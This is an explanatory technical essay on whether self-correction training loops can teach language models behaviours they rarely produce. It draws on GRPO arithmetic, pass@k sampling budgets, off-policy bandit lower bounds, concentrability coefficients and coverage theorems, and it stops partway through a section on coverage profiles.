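# Can self-generated corrections fix behaviours a model never produces correctly?

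## How self-correction training works and what "never" means

Language models can write some of their own training data. A model answers a question, criticises its answer and writes a new version. Engineers use a test to select the correct versions, then train the model on them. Developers use such loops for mathematics, programming, games and software tools, largely because they save people from writing worked answers by hand. Every loop depends on the model producing something worth training on, and researchers disagree about how much a loop can do when the model never or almost never produces the right behaviour.

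In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a marked square. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one early mistake can lose the game many moves later. Suppose a model plays a level eight times and loses every time, so it has no winning game to learn from. It then reads each lost game, writes a note on what went wrong, and plays again with the note in its prompt. If it wins any of these second games, engineers can train it on those wins. If it loses all eight, they still have no winning game to train it on.

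Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a loop much like this one in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*. They told their models the available actions but not the rules, and gave a reward of 1 for a solved level and 0 otherwise. On Sokoban, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged a reward of 0.06 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.87 with notes and second attempts, for about the same computation. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a larger model, scored 0.04 without them and only 0.20 with them. So the loop can help one model much more than another, and neither of these models scored exactly zero without it.

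### Five steps, three jobs

The base model is the model as it stands before the training in question. Like any language model it is a policy, meaning that for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. To sample is to draw one response from that distribution, which is why the same prompt can bring a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A self-correction pipeline puts the policy through five steps:

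1. Propose: the model samples one or more answers to the prompt.
2. Criticise: the same model reads an answer, with any feedback on it, and writes down what is wrong.
3. Revise: the model writes a new answer with the critique in its prompt. This new answer is a candidate fix.
4. Select: a verifier scores the candidate fixes, and the pipeline keeps those that pass.
5. Train: engineers adjust the model's parameters so that the kept fixes become more likely.

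A verifier is anything that scores a response for correctness, such as a unit test, a proof checker, a person, or a model acting as judge.

Pipelines differ in whether they train the model to revise its answers or to answer well without revising. Shi and colleagues remove the note before the last step, so that the model learns to give the improved answer straight from the original prompt. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checked and revised its own solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the cases that ended in a correct answer. Unlike the Sokoban players, that model still goes through a second round of checking on new problems.

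The five steps require three things, and a pipeline can fail at any of them. The model has to propose a correct fix, something has to recognise that the fix is correct, and the model has to learn from it in a way that changes its later behaviour.

Proposing fails when revision produces no correct answers. In the puzzle experiments of *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), feedback and further attempts helped most models, but Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct still solved no puzzles. Its attempts therefore contained no correct solutions to select for a training set.

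Recognising correct fixes is a separate weakness. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work on self-correction up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and identified feedback as the bottleneck. The problem is worse when correct fixes are rare. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is right, and a judge accepts every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, the judge keeps one right fix and about 100 wrong ones, so about 99% of the training set is wrong.

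A model can fail to learn self-correction even when the corrections it trains on are right. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) studies models that learn from a copy of themselves with access to the solution. One of its pilots trained two Qwen3 models on corrections that a verifier had passed. The more correction text went into training, the better the models predicted corrections on held-out questions. But when they had to continue from a mistaken beginning on their own, they scored lower than models trained without the corrections. The pilot was small, with about a hundred questions per model. Still, a falling training loss is poor evidence that a model will correct its own mistakes.

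### How sampled answers change a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on sampled answers that an automatic check has scored. A common recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a compact account of its arithmetic. The trainer samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and the verifier marks each answer 1 or 0. Each answer gets an advantage: its own mark minus the group's average mark, divided by the spread of the marks. The optimiser then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving aside some standard safeguards against large steps, Bay and Yearick proved that the update for one prompt comes to

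$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ is the number of correct answers, $\bar{s}_{+}$ is the average change of parameters that would make the correct answers more likely, and $\bar{s}_{-}$ is the same for the wrong ones. With four correct answers out of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.5. With one it is 0.33. With none, every mark equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the reward supplies no gradient, which is to say no direction in which to move the parameters. Eight wrong answers may differ a great deal in quality, but pass/fail marks hide the difference.

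Groups with no signal are common on ordinary data. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. At the usual group size of eight, 44% of problems would give a group with no signal because the answers are all wrong or all right. At a group size of 64, the share is still 17%. An entire run can also lack signal. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the base model.

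"No gradient" needs two qualifications. First, many GRPO runs include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this term does not vanish when the advantages do. However, it pulls the model back towards the reference and gives no information about the right answer. Second, and more importantly, a trainer can compare each mark with a fixed threshold instead of the group average, so that all eight wrong answers count as bad and the update pushes away from all of them. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that this push, on average and for small steps, raises the chance of a success in the next group. But the average push is proportional to the gradient of the success rate, which shrinks as successes become rarer. At one success in 10,000 it is very small, and moving away from eight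 wrong answers mostly means moving towards other wrong answers.

Another option is to change the reward. A sparse reward is given only for a fully correct response, while a dense reward also gives credit for partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of producing one exact film quotation. Its sparse reward is given when the quotation appears in the output. Its dense reward is based on how many edits separate the output from the quotation, so two wrong outputs can get different scores and a group of failures can still provide a training signal. However, whoever designs a dense reward has to know what partial progress looks like.

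It also matters where the training text comes from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as a person, another model or a much older version of the same model. Candidate fixes fall between the two, because the model wrote them with a critique in its prompt and might rarely, if ever, have produced them from the plain prompt. Shi and colleagues therefore treat their last training step as off-policy and add measures to keep it stable.

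### "Never" depends on the budget

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives non-zero probability, however small. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and never returns exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *The Invisible Leash?* that the model gives every finite string, including the right answer, some probability unless the sampling procedure forbids some tokens. Some procedures exclude the least likely tokens at every step, which can make a response impossible.

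That guarantee has little practical value. If a model gives each token of a particular 100-token answer a probability of one tenth, the whole answer has probability $10^{-100}$, which is too small for it ever to be sampled in practice. Coverage, the total probability the policy places on all correct responses, matters more. Theorists measure the lack of coverage with coverage coefficients, which grow as good responses become rarer under the sampling policy. For practical purposes, a response is in the support if it turns up within the sampling budget.

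The usual yardstick is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

| True success rate | 8 samples | 256 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2.5% | 95% |
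| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 3% |

In the row for 1 in 10,000, a trainer who samples eight answers per prompt will almost certainly see eight failures. An evaluator who draws 256 samples from the same model will probably report that it cannot do the task, while someone who draws 30,000 will very likely find a correct answer.

We also need to work out which success rates could have produced a count of zero. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with $n$ failures is the one that would still give $n$ failures 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives roughly $p = 3/n$. Zero successes in 256 tries therefore allow a true rate of up to about 1.2%, and at that rate about half of all groups of 64 tries would contain a correct answer. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 8,192 failures in a row are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.037%, or one success in 2,700 tries.

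In their measurements, the base model solved none of a set of dice problems with four samples per problem, but it solved 2% with eight samples, 32% with 128, 54% with 2,048, and all of them with 8,192. If the evaluation had stopped at four samples, the model would have seemed unable to solve these problems.

However, a single success is seldom enough to train on. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. When the training games showed the timely switch in at most one of every 232 decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it. The expected number of groups with at least one winning switch predicted success,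 and about 35 such groups gave even odds. The researchers regard that threshold as specific to their puzzle world and training recipe. As an illustration only, at a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and with groups of eight, collecting 35 such groups would take about 350,000 sampled answers, over ten times the number needed to see one correct answer with 95% confidence.

### The prompt changes what the model can produce

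All these rates belong to a model together with a prompt. A request for revision, a failed attempt or a critique changes the distribution from which the next answer comes, and a response that is hopelessly rare after the bare question may be fairly common after a good critique. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the first answer and $c$ the critique, one pass through the pipeline produces a right fix with probability

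$$\sum_{y,\,c} \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi(c \mid x, y)\,P(\text{right fix} \mid x, y, c),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the policy. This is the success rate of the revision, averaged over the failures and critiques that the model actually writes.

Averaging over good and bad critiques can remove most of the benefit of revision. Suppose the model succeeds once in 10,000 tries without a critique, and once in 100 with a critique that identifies the real error. If every critique were that good, 256 passes would have a 92% chance of producing a correct fix. If only one critique in 50 is that good and the rest don't help, the average success rate is about 3 in 10,000, and 256 passes have about a 7% chance. That is still better than the 2.5% chance from direct sampling, but the gain is limited by how rarely the model writes a good critique.

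Adding a hint to the prompt can raise the success rate. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that when the prompt included the opening part of a reference solution, success rose almost steadily as that part grew longer. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models solved 36–50% of the problems unaided and another 23–33% after seeing a few steps of reasoning. But such hints are outside information, meaning anything the model did not generate that helps it produce a fix. The fullest form of outside information is a demonstration, a complete example of the wanted behaviour by a person or another model. Success after a hint shows that the model can finish a solution from there, but not that it would have written the hint itself. The Sokoban loop also included some outside information, since the game returned written feedback on each attempt.

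Context can also make a model more likely to repeat a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that had called a software tool wrongly and then received an error message. With the failed call and the message in the prompt, all six became more likely to write the same call again, on average by 17.38 nats of log-probability, a factor of about 35 million. Most of the effect came from the call being in the text, which the models tended to copy. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of the items, compared with none before the failure. A Python error trace, however, did steer the models away from the program that had caused it. Still, in a pipeline that shows a model its own failures, the model may be less likely to answer correctly from the revision prompt than from the original question.

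A claim that a pipeline can "never" produce some behaviour therefore has to cover every prompt the pipeline builds, including those containing failed attempts and critiques. Those prompts change during training. Shi and colleagues store notes that led to success and show them to the model in later episodes, so a late revision starts from a more informative prompt than an early one. The policy also changes during training. In the tool-switching puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the chance of a winning switch on fresh problems grew 2.5-fold over 100 training steps in runs that used each training problem eight times, but fell to 0.7 of its starting value in runs that used each problem only once.

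## What off-policy reinforcement learning proves about missing actions

Off-policy learning means evaluating or improving one policy with data that another policy gathered. For example, a hospital may want to use records of its doctors' treatment choices to estimate how a new treatment rule would have done, without trying it on patients. The doctors' habits, which produced the records, are the logging policy, and the new rule is the target policy. Training on a stored batch of corrections is similar. The logging policy is the base model prompted with a failed attempt and a critique, and the target policy is a model that answers correctly on the first try.

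In this literature, an action is whatever the policy chooses, such as a treatment or a whole response. A state, or context, is the situation in which it chooses, such as a patient's chart or a prompt. The simplest problem is the bandit, named after slot machines, where each episode ends after the learner picks one of several arms and receives a reward.

### Reweighting the log

The standard way to judge a target policy is to reweight the log. If the target policy $\pi$ would choose a logged action twice as often as the logging policy $\pi_0$ did, the reward for that action counts double. The weight is the importance ratio, and the estimate from $n$ logged choices is

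$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i .$$

Suppose the doctors gave treatment B to 20% of patients, B always yields a reward of 1, and the target rule is to give B to everyone. Each B record then has a weight of 5, and every other record has a weight of 0. A thousand records contain about 200 Bs, so the estimate is about 1, the correct value. If the doctors gave B to only 2% of patients, the estimate is still right on average, but it depends on about 20 records with a weight of 50 each. If they never gave B, every record has a weight of 0, so the estimate is 0 regardless of B's actual reward.

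*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the estimate leaves out exactly the reward that the target policy would earn on actions the logging policy never takes. More data of the same kind do not help. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that when the log and the target policy have no actions in common, the estimate is always zero and has no variance. Repeated studies would therefore all produce the same wrong number.

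The error can also favour the wrong policy. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are actions that are missing from the log and worth −1 each, the estimate leaves out the −0.6 they contribute and puts the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. They proved that a learner who picks the policy with the best estimate can suffer this kind of loss even with infinite data.

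The problem is worse for sequences of actions because the ratios multiply. In their survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) show that if the ratio at each step can be as large as $C_{\mathcal{A}}$, the ratio for $H$ steps can reach $(C_{\mathcal{A}})^H$, and the number of records needed grows in proportion. A ratio of 2 at each of 30 steps gives a total ratio of about a billion. They add that this growth is sometimes an artefact of the method. If many different histories lead to the same state, a learner can pool what happened there and estimate the value of each action separately. Pooling helps less with text, because the state is normally everything written so far, and texts with different openings never become identical.

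### Two worlds with the same data

No method can recover the value of a missing action, by reweighting or otherwise, and a bandit with two arms is enough to prove this.

Arm A always gives a reward of ½. Arm B gives a reward of 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2. The logging policy pulled only A, so in both worlds the log is the same list of As, each with a reward of ½. A learning algorithm given only this log must therefore return the same policy in both worlds. Let $q$ be the probability that this policy pulls B.

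In world 1 the best possible reward is 1 and the policy earns $q + (1-q)/2$, so it loses $(1-q)/2$. In world 2 the best possible reward is ½ and the policy earns $(1-q)/2$, so it loses $q/2$. The two losses add up to

$$\frac{1-q}{2} + \frac{q}{2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

which means that the larger of them is at least ¼. Tossing a coin between the arms ($q = ½$) achieves exactly ¼ in both worlds, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss. The number of records does not appear anywhere in the argument.

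A similar bound holds when the logging policy almost never pulls B. If it pulls B with probability $p$, a log of $n$ records contains no B with probability $(1-p)^n$, and any method's worst-case loss is at least $(1-p)^n/4$. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 0.23 for a log of 1,000 records and about 0.01 for a log of 30,000.

The argument requires both worlds to be possible. If the learner already knows that B resembles A, or that similar arms give similar rewards, it can rule one of them out. Sachdeva and colleagues study this remedy as reward extrapolation, in which a second model predicts rewards for the missing actions and the final estimate is only as good as those predictions. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) instead uses similar contexts in which the logging policy chose different actions for very similar people. Neural networks also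 generalise across similar inputs, which is why a language model can sometimes do something that its training data never contained, but this depends on a resemblance that cannot be confirmed from the log.

### How much coverage is enough

In this field the coverage coefficient usually goes by the name of concentrability. Chen and Jiang (2019), who credit the original definition to Munos (2003), use a simplified version in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which the state is $s$ and the action is $a$. Let $\nu$ be any distribution over states and actions that some policy could produce after some number of steps. The coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which

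$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and all such } \nu .$$

They proved that a standard method of learning the value of actions by repeated regression needs a number of records proportional to $C$.

This version is very demanding because it covers every policy, including terrible ones. If 99.9% of the pulls in a log are of the good arm and 0.1% are of the bad arm, finding a good policy from it should be easy, but a policy that always pulls the bad arm raises $C$ to 1,000. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) makes this objection with a similar example.

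Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) therefore built their theory in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* on a coefficient for a single comparison policy $\pi$, the smallest $C^{\pi}$ for which

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{\pi} \quad \text{for all } s, a .$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later steps counting for less, and $C^{\star}$ is the coefficient of the best policy. In a bandit, $C^{\star}$ is one divided by the best arm's share of the data, so it is about 1.001 for the log with 99.9% good pulls. If only 0.1% of the pulls were good, it would be 1,000. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) had already ranked many such coefficients and noted that one tied to a single policy can be finite when the corresponding coefficient over all policies is infinite.

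For bandits with $C^{\star}$ of 2 or more, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved bounds from both sides. With $N$ records and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm falls short of the best arm by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\star}}{N}},$$

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can promise to do better than this rate in every such problem. An upper bound alone would leave open whether a cleverer learner could manage with fewer data. With the matching lower bound, the coefficient is a property of the data. If the best arm makes up 1 in 10,000 records and the learner may fall short by 0.1, it needs on the order of a million records. With fewer records than $C^{\star}$, the worst-case shortfall is of the same order as the whole range of rewards. With a best arm that never appears, $C^{\star}$ is infinite and no number of records is enough.

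Later work has extended the result but kept its central quantity, single-policy concentrability. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound for problems with many states and steps, and methods that first estimate a model of the environment reach it up to logarithmic factors. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies learners that are penalized for moving away from a reference policy, as in most language-model training, and still starts from single-policy concentrability.

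### Pessimism

The algorithm behind the upper bound favours actions that are well represented in the data. Picking the action with the highest average reward in the log can fail even when the best action is common. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of ½ and appears 1,000 times in the log, while nine others each give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of those nine appears only once, with a reward of 1, its average is 1 and the learner picks it.

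A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each average, and the penalty is larger for arms with few records. Rashidinejad and colleagues use

$$\hat{r}(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $\hat{r}(a)$ is the average reward of arm $a$ in the log, $N(a)$ is its number of records, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With ten arms and $\delta$ at 5%, the lucky arm scores 1 − 1.73 = −0.73 and the well-tested arm scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The learner now picks the right one.

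*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) splits a greedy learner's shortfall into two parts. The first, spurious correlation, arises because the learner chooses an action using the same noisy data that made the action look good. Such a penalty, suitably chosen, removes this part. The second, intrinsic uncertainty, arises when the data barely cover what the best policy does, and the paper proves that no algorithm can remove it. Pessimism therefore makes the best use of a poor log, but it works by steering the learner away from rare actions. If the right action is rare, a pessimistic learner will usually choose the best action that the log covers well instead.

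Self-correction pipelines are subject to spurious correlation when they keep the candidate fix that a fallible judge scores highest. The more candidates the judge scores, the more likely the winner was chosen because of a scoring error. Penalizing unusual candidates would help against such errors, but it would also penalize a correct answer of a kind the model rarely writes.

### Why expert data are easy

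When an expert produced the log, the data policy and the best policy are the same and $C^{\star}$ is 1. For a bandit with $C^{\star}$ below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the log, so the learner can ignore the rewards and copy the most common choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the expected loss from copying shrinks exponentially as the log grows. When $C^{\star}$ is above 2, copying can fail completely, because the most common choice may not be the best one.

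With $S$ different contexts, where $S$ is at least 2, the matching bounds for their pessimistic algorithm are, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^{\star}-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}.$$

For expert data, the first term vanishes and leaves $S/N$, which comes from contexts where the log contains no example of the best action. Quadrupling the number of records then cuts the error to a quarter, whereas with ordinary data it would only halve the error.

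A perfect verifier can turn a model's own output into something close to expert data. If a fraction $p$ of $N$ candidate fixes are right, the verifier keeps about $pN$ of them, and copying those is safe. But it does not supply correct fixes that the model never produced. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a million candidates leave about 100 training examples, and a prompt with no correct candidates contributes nothing. A written demonstration for each prompt gives the same coefficient of 1 without generating candidates that are then discarded, which is the simplest theoretical case for demonstrations.

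### Coverage of situations and coverage of actions

A large coefficient can have two quite different causes. For problems with contexts but only one step, Rashidinejad and colleagues require that $\rho(s)/\mu(s,\pi^{\star}(s))$ stays below $C^{\star}$ in every context, where $\rho(s)$ is how often context $s$ comes up in use and $\pi^{\star}(s)$ is the best action there. Since $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the context times the share of the action within it, the ratio splits into two factors:

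$$\frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s,\pi^{\star}(s))} = \underbrace{\frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}}_{\text{situations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{\mu(\pi^{\star}(s) \mid s)}}_{\text{actions}} .$$

The situation factor is large when the data contain too few examples of the situations the learner will meet, and the action factor is large when those situations are present but the right response to them rarely is.

In self-correction, the situation is a prompt together with a failed attempt, and training changes which attempts the model makes. Suppose a correction dataset contains 95% arithmetic slips and 5% misread questions, each followed by a correct fix. The action factor is 1, its best possible value. After some training, the model rarely makes arithmetic slips, and misreadings make up 80% of its remaining mistakes. The situation factor for misreadings is now 0.80/0.05 = 16, so the coefficient is also 16. If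 the dataset had contained no misreadings, the coefficient would be infinite, even though every fix in the dataset is correct. Researchers who trained models on fixed sets of corrections have also found this mismatch between the mistakes in the data and the mistakes the model still makes.

When a learner has to generalise over many states, even data that cover the best policy's situations may not be enough, because the learner can reach states outside the data. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example. From a starting state, going left leads to a state where every action earns a reward of 1. Going right leads to a state where one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and which action earns the reward differs between two possible worlds. The data cover the start and the left-hand state but not the right-hand one. In both worlds, left and right are equally good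 if the next action is optimal, so a learner that works only from the values of optimal play has no basis for preferring left. If it goes right, it has no data about which action is rewarded and may choose the wrong one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a more elaborate hard case in which the data cover the optimal policy with a coefficient of only 2.

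### When the learner can gather new data

If the learner can try arm B, it can solve the two-armed problem with a single pull, so the loss of ¼ came entirely from the fixed log. With noisy rewards it needs more pulls, but only enough to tell the two payoffs apart.

Trial and error is practical only when there are few things to try. Chen and Jiang proved their negative result with a tree in which each node has $|\mathcal{A}|$ branches and each path is $H$ steps long. Every path ends in a reward of 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is one half on all paths except one, where it is slightly higher. Even a learner that can explore freely needs on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ trials to find that path, because the reward on one path gives no information about any other. Ten branches and ten steps give ten billion paths. When a language model searches for one exact sequence of tokens with a pass/fail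 check, it is searching a tree of this kind, with tens of thousands of branches at each node. The search is feasible in practice because the model does not choose branches uniformly.

Hybrid reinforcement learning combines a fixed dataset with new interaction, so that the dataset narrows the search. Song and colleagues' algorithm, Hy-Q, follows its current policy for a while in each round, adds the experience to a growing collection, and re-estimates the value of every action from the old and new data together. After each round, either the estimates are accurate wherever the current policy goes, and the policy is about as good as any that the fixed data cover, or the policy has reached somewhere unfamiliar and the new data correct the estimates. In the earlier example, the algorithm visits the unlit right-hand state, receives no reward, and learns from it. Over $T$ rounds, the average shortfall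 against a covered policy shrinks in proportion to $C/\sqrt{T}$, where $C$ is that policy's coverage coefficient, which is never larger than the density ratios above require.

Given 100,000 recorded transitions from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard to explore, Hy-Q learned nearly ten times faster than an online method designed for the game. A purely offline method failed with the same records. Imitation did reasonably well when at least 80% of the records came from an expert. When half came from random play, imitation failed but Hy-Q still learned. The recorded data have to stay in the training mix throughout. If the learner only starts with them and then switches to its own experience, their share shrinks and it may forget what it learned from them.

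Mixing the two sources does not always help. *Policy Finetuning* (2021) proved that when a reference policy covers the best policy in the single-policy sense, the optimal worst-case strategy in small problems is either to gather data with the reference policy and learn offline or to ignore it and explore. Its hybrid algorithm has an advantage only under weaker assumptions about coverage. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looked beyond the worst case and proved that a combination can beat both. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) notes that regret (the total reward lost while learning) can be worse than that of learning online from scratch when the offline data have poor coverage. In an example from *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), the old data come from a slightly different environment and show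 only arm 3, while arm 1 is now the best. The learner has to explore as much as if it had no old data, no matter how many records of arm 3 it has.

### What carries over to self-correction

A pipeline that trains once on a stored set of corrections is an offline learner, and the theory applies to it with little change. Most pipelines can do more, and *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes this wider setting. For each prompt, the learner can submit responses of its choice, generated by the base model or any other procedure, and receives a reward for each. Learning from a fixed log of the base model's responses is the special case in which the learner doesn't choose what to submit.

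The biggest difference is the verifier. A hospital cannot look up what an untried treatment would have done, but a unit test can score any program, including one the model would never write. The two-world argument then fails, because the pipeline can measure arm B's reward once it has B. Finding B is a search problem, for which theorists have proved separate bounds for language models. An exact check also reduces the number of samples needed. The earlier calculation required a million records partly to average out noise, whereas with a reliable pass/fail test, the roughly 30,000 samples it takes to see one success are enough.

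Without such a check, the older problem returns if the verifier is itself a model that learned from examples and none of them resembled the candidate it is scoring. Its score is then an extrapolation, and the examples may be consistent with the candidate being either good or bad. Sampling more candidates does not settle which it is.

Results about exact zeros apply only partly to language models, because a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore assume positive probabilities throughout *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* This makes the coefficients finite, so a missing response is extremely hard to learn, but not impossible like a bandit's missing arm. Revision can lower the coefficient. In the earlier illustration, a good critique cuts it from 10,000 to 100, but good critiques are so rare that revision as a whole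 lowers it only to about 3,400. In these terms, a critique is useful to the extent that it makes the revising model a better logging policy.

The lower bounds also treat actions as unrelated unless the learner has assumptions that connect them, so they are probably too pessimistic for neural networks. Training on corrections for easy problems may raise the success rate on hard problems that contributed no corrections. The bounds neither rule this out nor guarantee it, so experiments are needed to show whether it happens.

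The split between situations and actions carries over best to self-correction. Sampling fresh attempts from the current model keeps the situations up to date, since the mistakes collected are the ones the model now makes. It helps much less with the action factor. If the model almost never writes the right fix for a certain mistake, a new batch will contain many examples of the mistake but still almost no correct fixes.

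## Coverage theorems for language models

When a reliable check can score any response, improving a model becomes a search for responses that pass. Theorists have worked out how much work this search takes and whether the model can still produce correct responses after training. Most of their results depend on how often the base model responds correctly.

### Response coverage and best-of-N

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with response coverage. For a prompt $x$, let $\mathcal{Y}^{\star}_x$ be the set of responses with the highest possible reward. With a pass/fail check, these are the correct responses. The response coverage of a policy $\pi$ is

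$$C_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^{\star}_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where the average runs over prompts. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ samples on average to produce one success, so $C_\pi$ is the average number of samples needed per prompt, and smaller is better. For a single prompt, it plays the same role as the concentrability coefficient of a bandit.

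Hard prompts dominate this average. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on each of 99 prompts and once in 10,000 tries on the hundredth. Its average success rate is 49.5%, but its response coverage is about 102. If the success probability on the last prompt were zero, the response coverage would be infinite, however well the model did on the other 99.

The simplest way to use coverage is best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It fails on a prompt only if all $N$ responses fall outside $\mathcal{Y}^{\star}_x$, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. Since $(1-p)(1+p)$ is at most 1, and expanding $(1+p)^N$ gives at least $1+Np$,

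$$(1-p)^N \le \frac{1}{(1+p)^N} \le \frac{1}{1+Np} < \frac{1}{Np}.$$

Averaging over prompts gives a failure rate of at most $C_\pi/N$.

If every prompt has a success rate of 1 in 10,000, then the response coverage $C_\pi$ is 10,000, and the bound requires 200,000 samples per prompt to bring failures down to 5%. The exact formula gives only 30,000. The bound is larger because it has to hold for every mix of prompts with the same response coverage. Suppose the model always solves two thirds of the prompts and has a success rate of 1 in 30,000 on each of the others. The response coverage is still about 10,000, but 30,000 samples per prompt would leave 12% of the prompts unsolved. Even for the worst mix, about 74,000 samples per prompt are enough, so the bound is too high by a factor of about 2.7.

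### Where coverage comes from

An infinite average is not very informative when only one prompt in a hundred is hopeless. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure called the coverage profile. It compares a model $\hat{\pi}$ with another policy $\pi$, such as an expert who always answers correctly:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

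The coverage profile at $N$ is the share of the expert's responses that the expert gives at least $N$ times as often as the model does. If each prompt has one right response, the model that never answers one prompt in a hundred correctly has a coverage profile of 1% for any $N$ above 2. Chen and colleagues proved that best-of-N, with a number of samples proportional to $N$, falls short of the expert by about the coverage profile. A low coverage profile is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work.

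They then explain why pretraining tends to produce good coverage. A model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, and its loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that text. If it gives a text $N$ times less probability than the text has in the data, its loss on that text is $\ln N$ higher than if the two probabilities matched. It can't offset much of this on other texts, because its probabilities have to add up to one. A model that underestimates the probability of many texts in this way will therefore have a clearly higher loss than a model that doesn't.

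However, the size of the loss is a poor guide to coverage. The average extra loss over a whole response is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it usually grows with the length of the response. Chen and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

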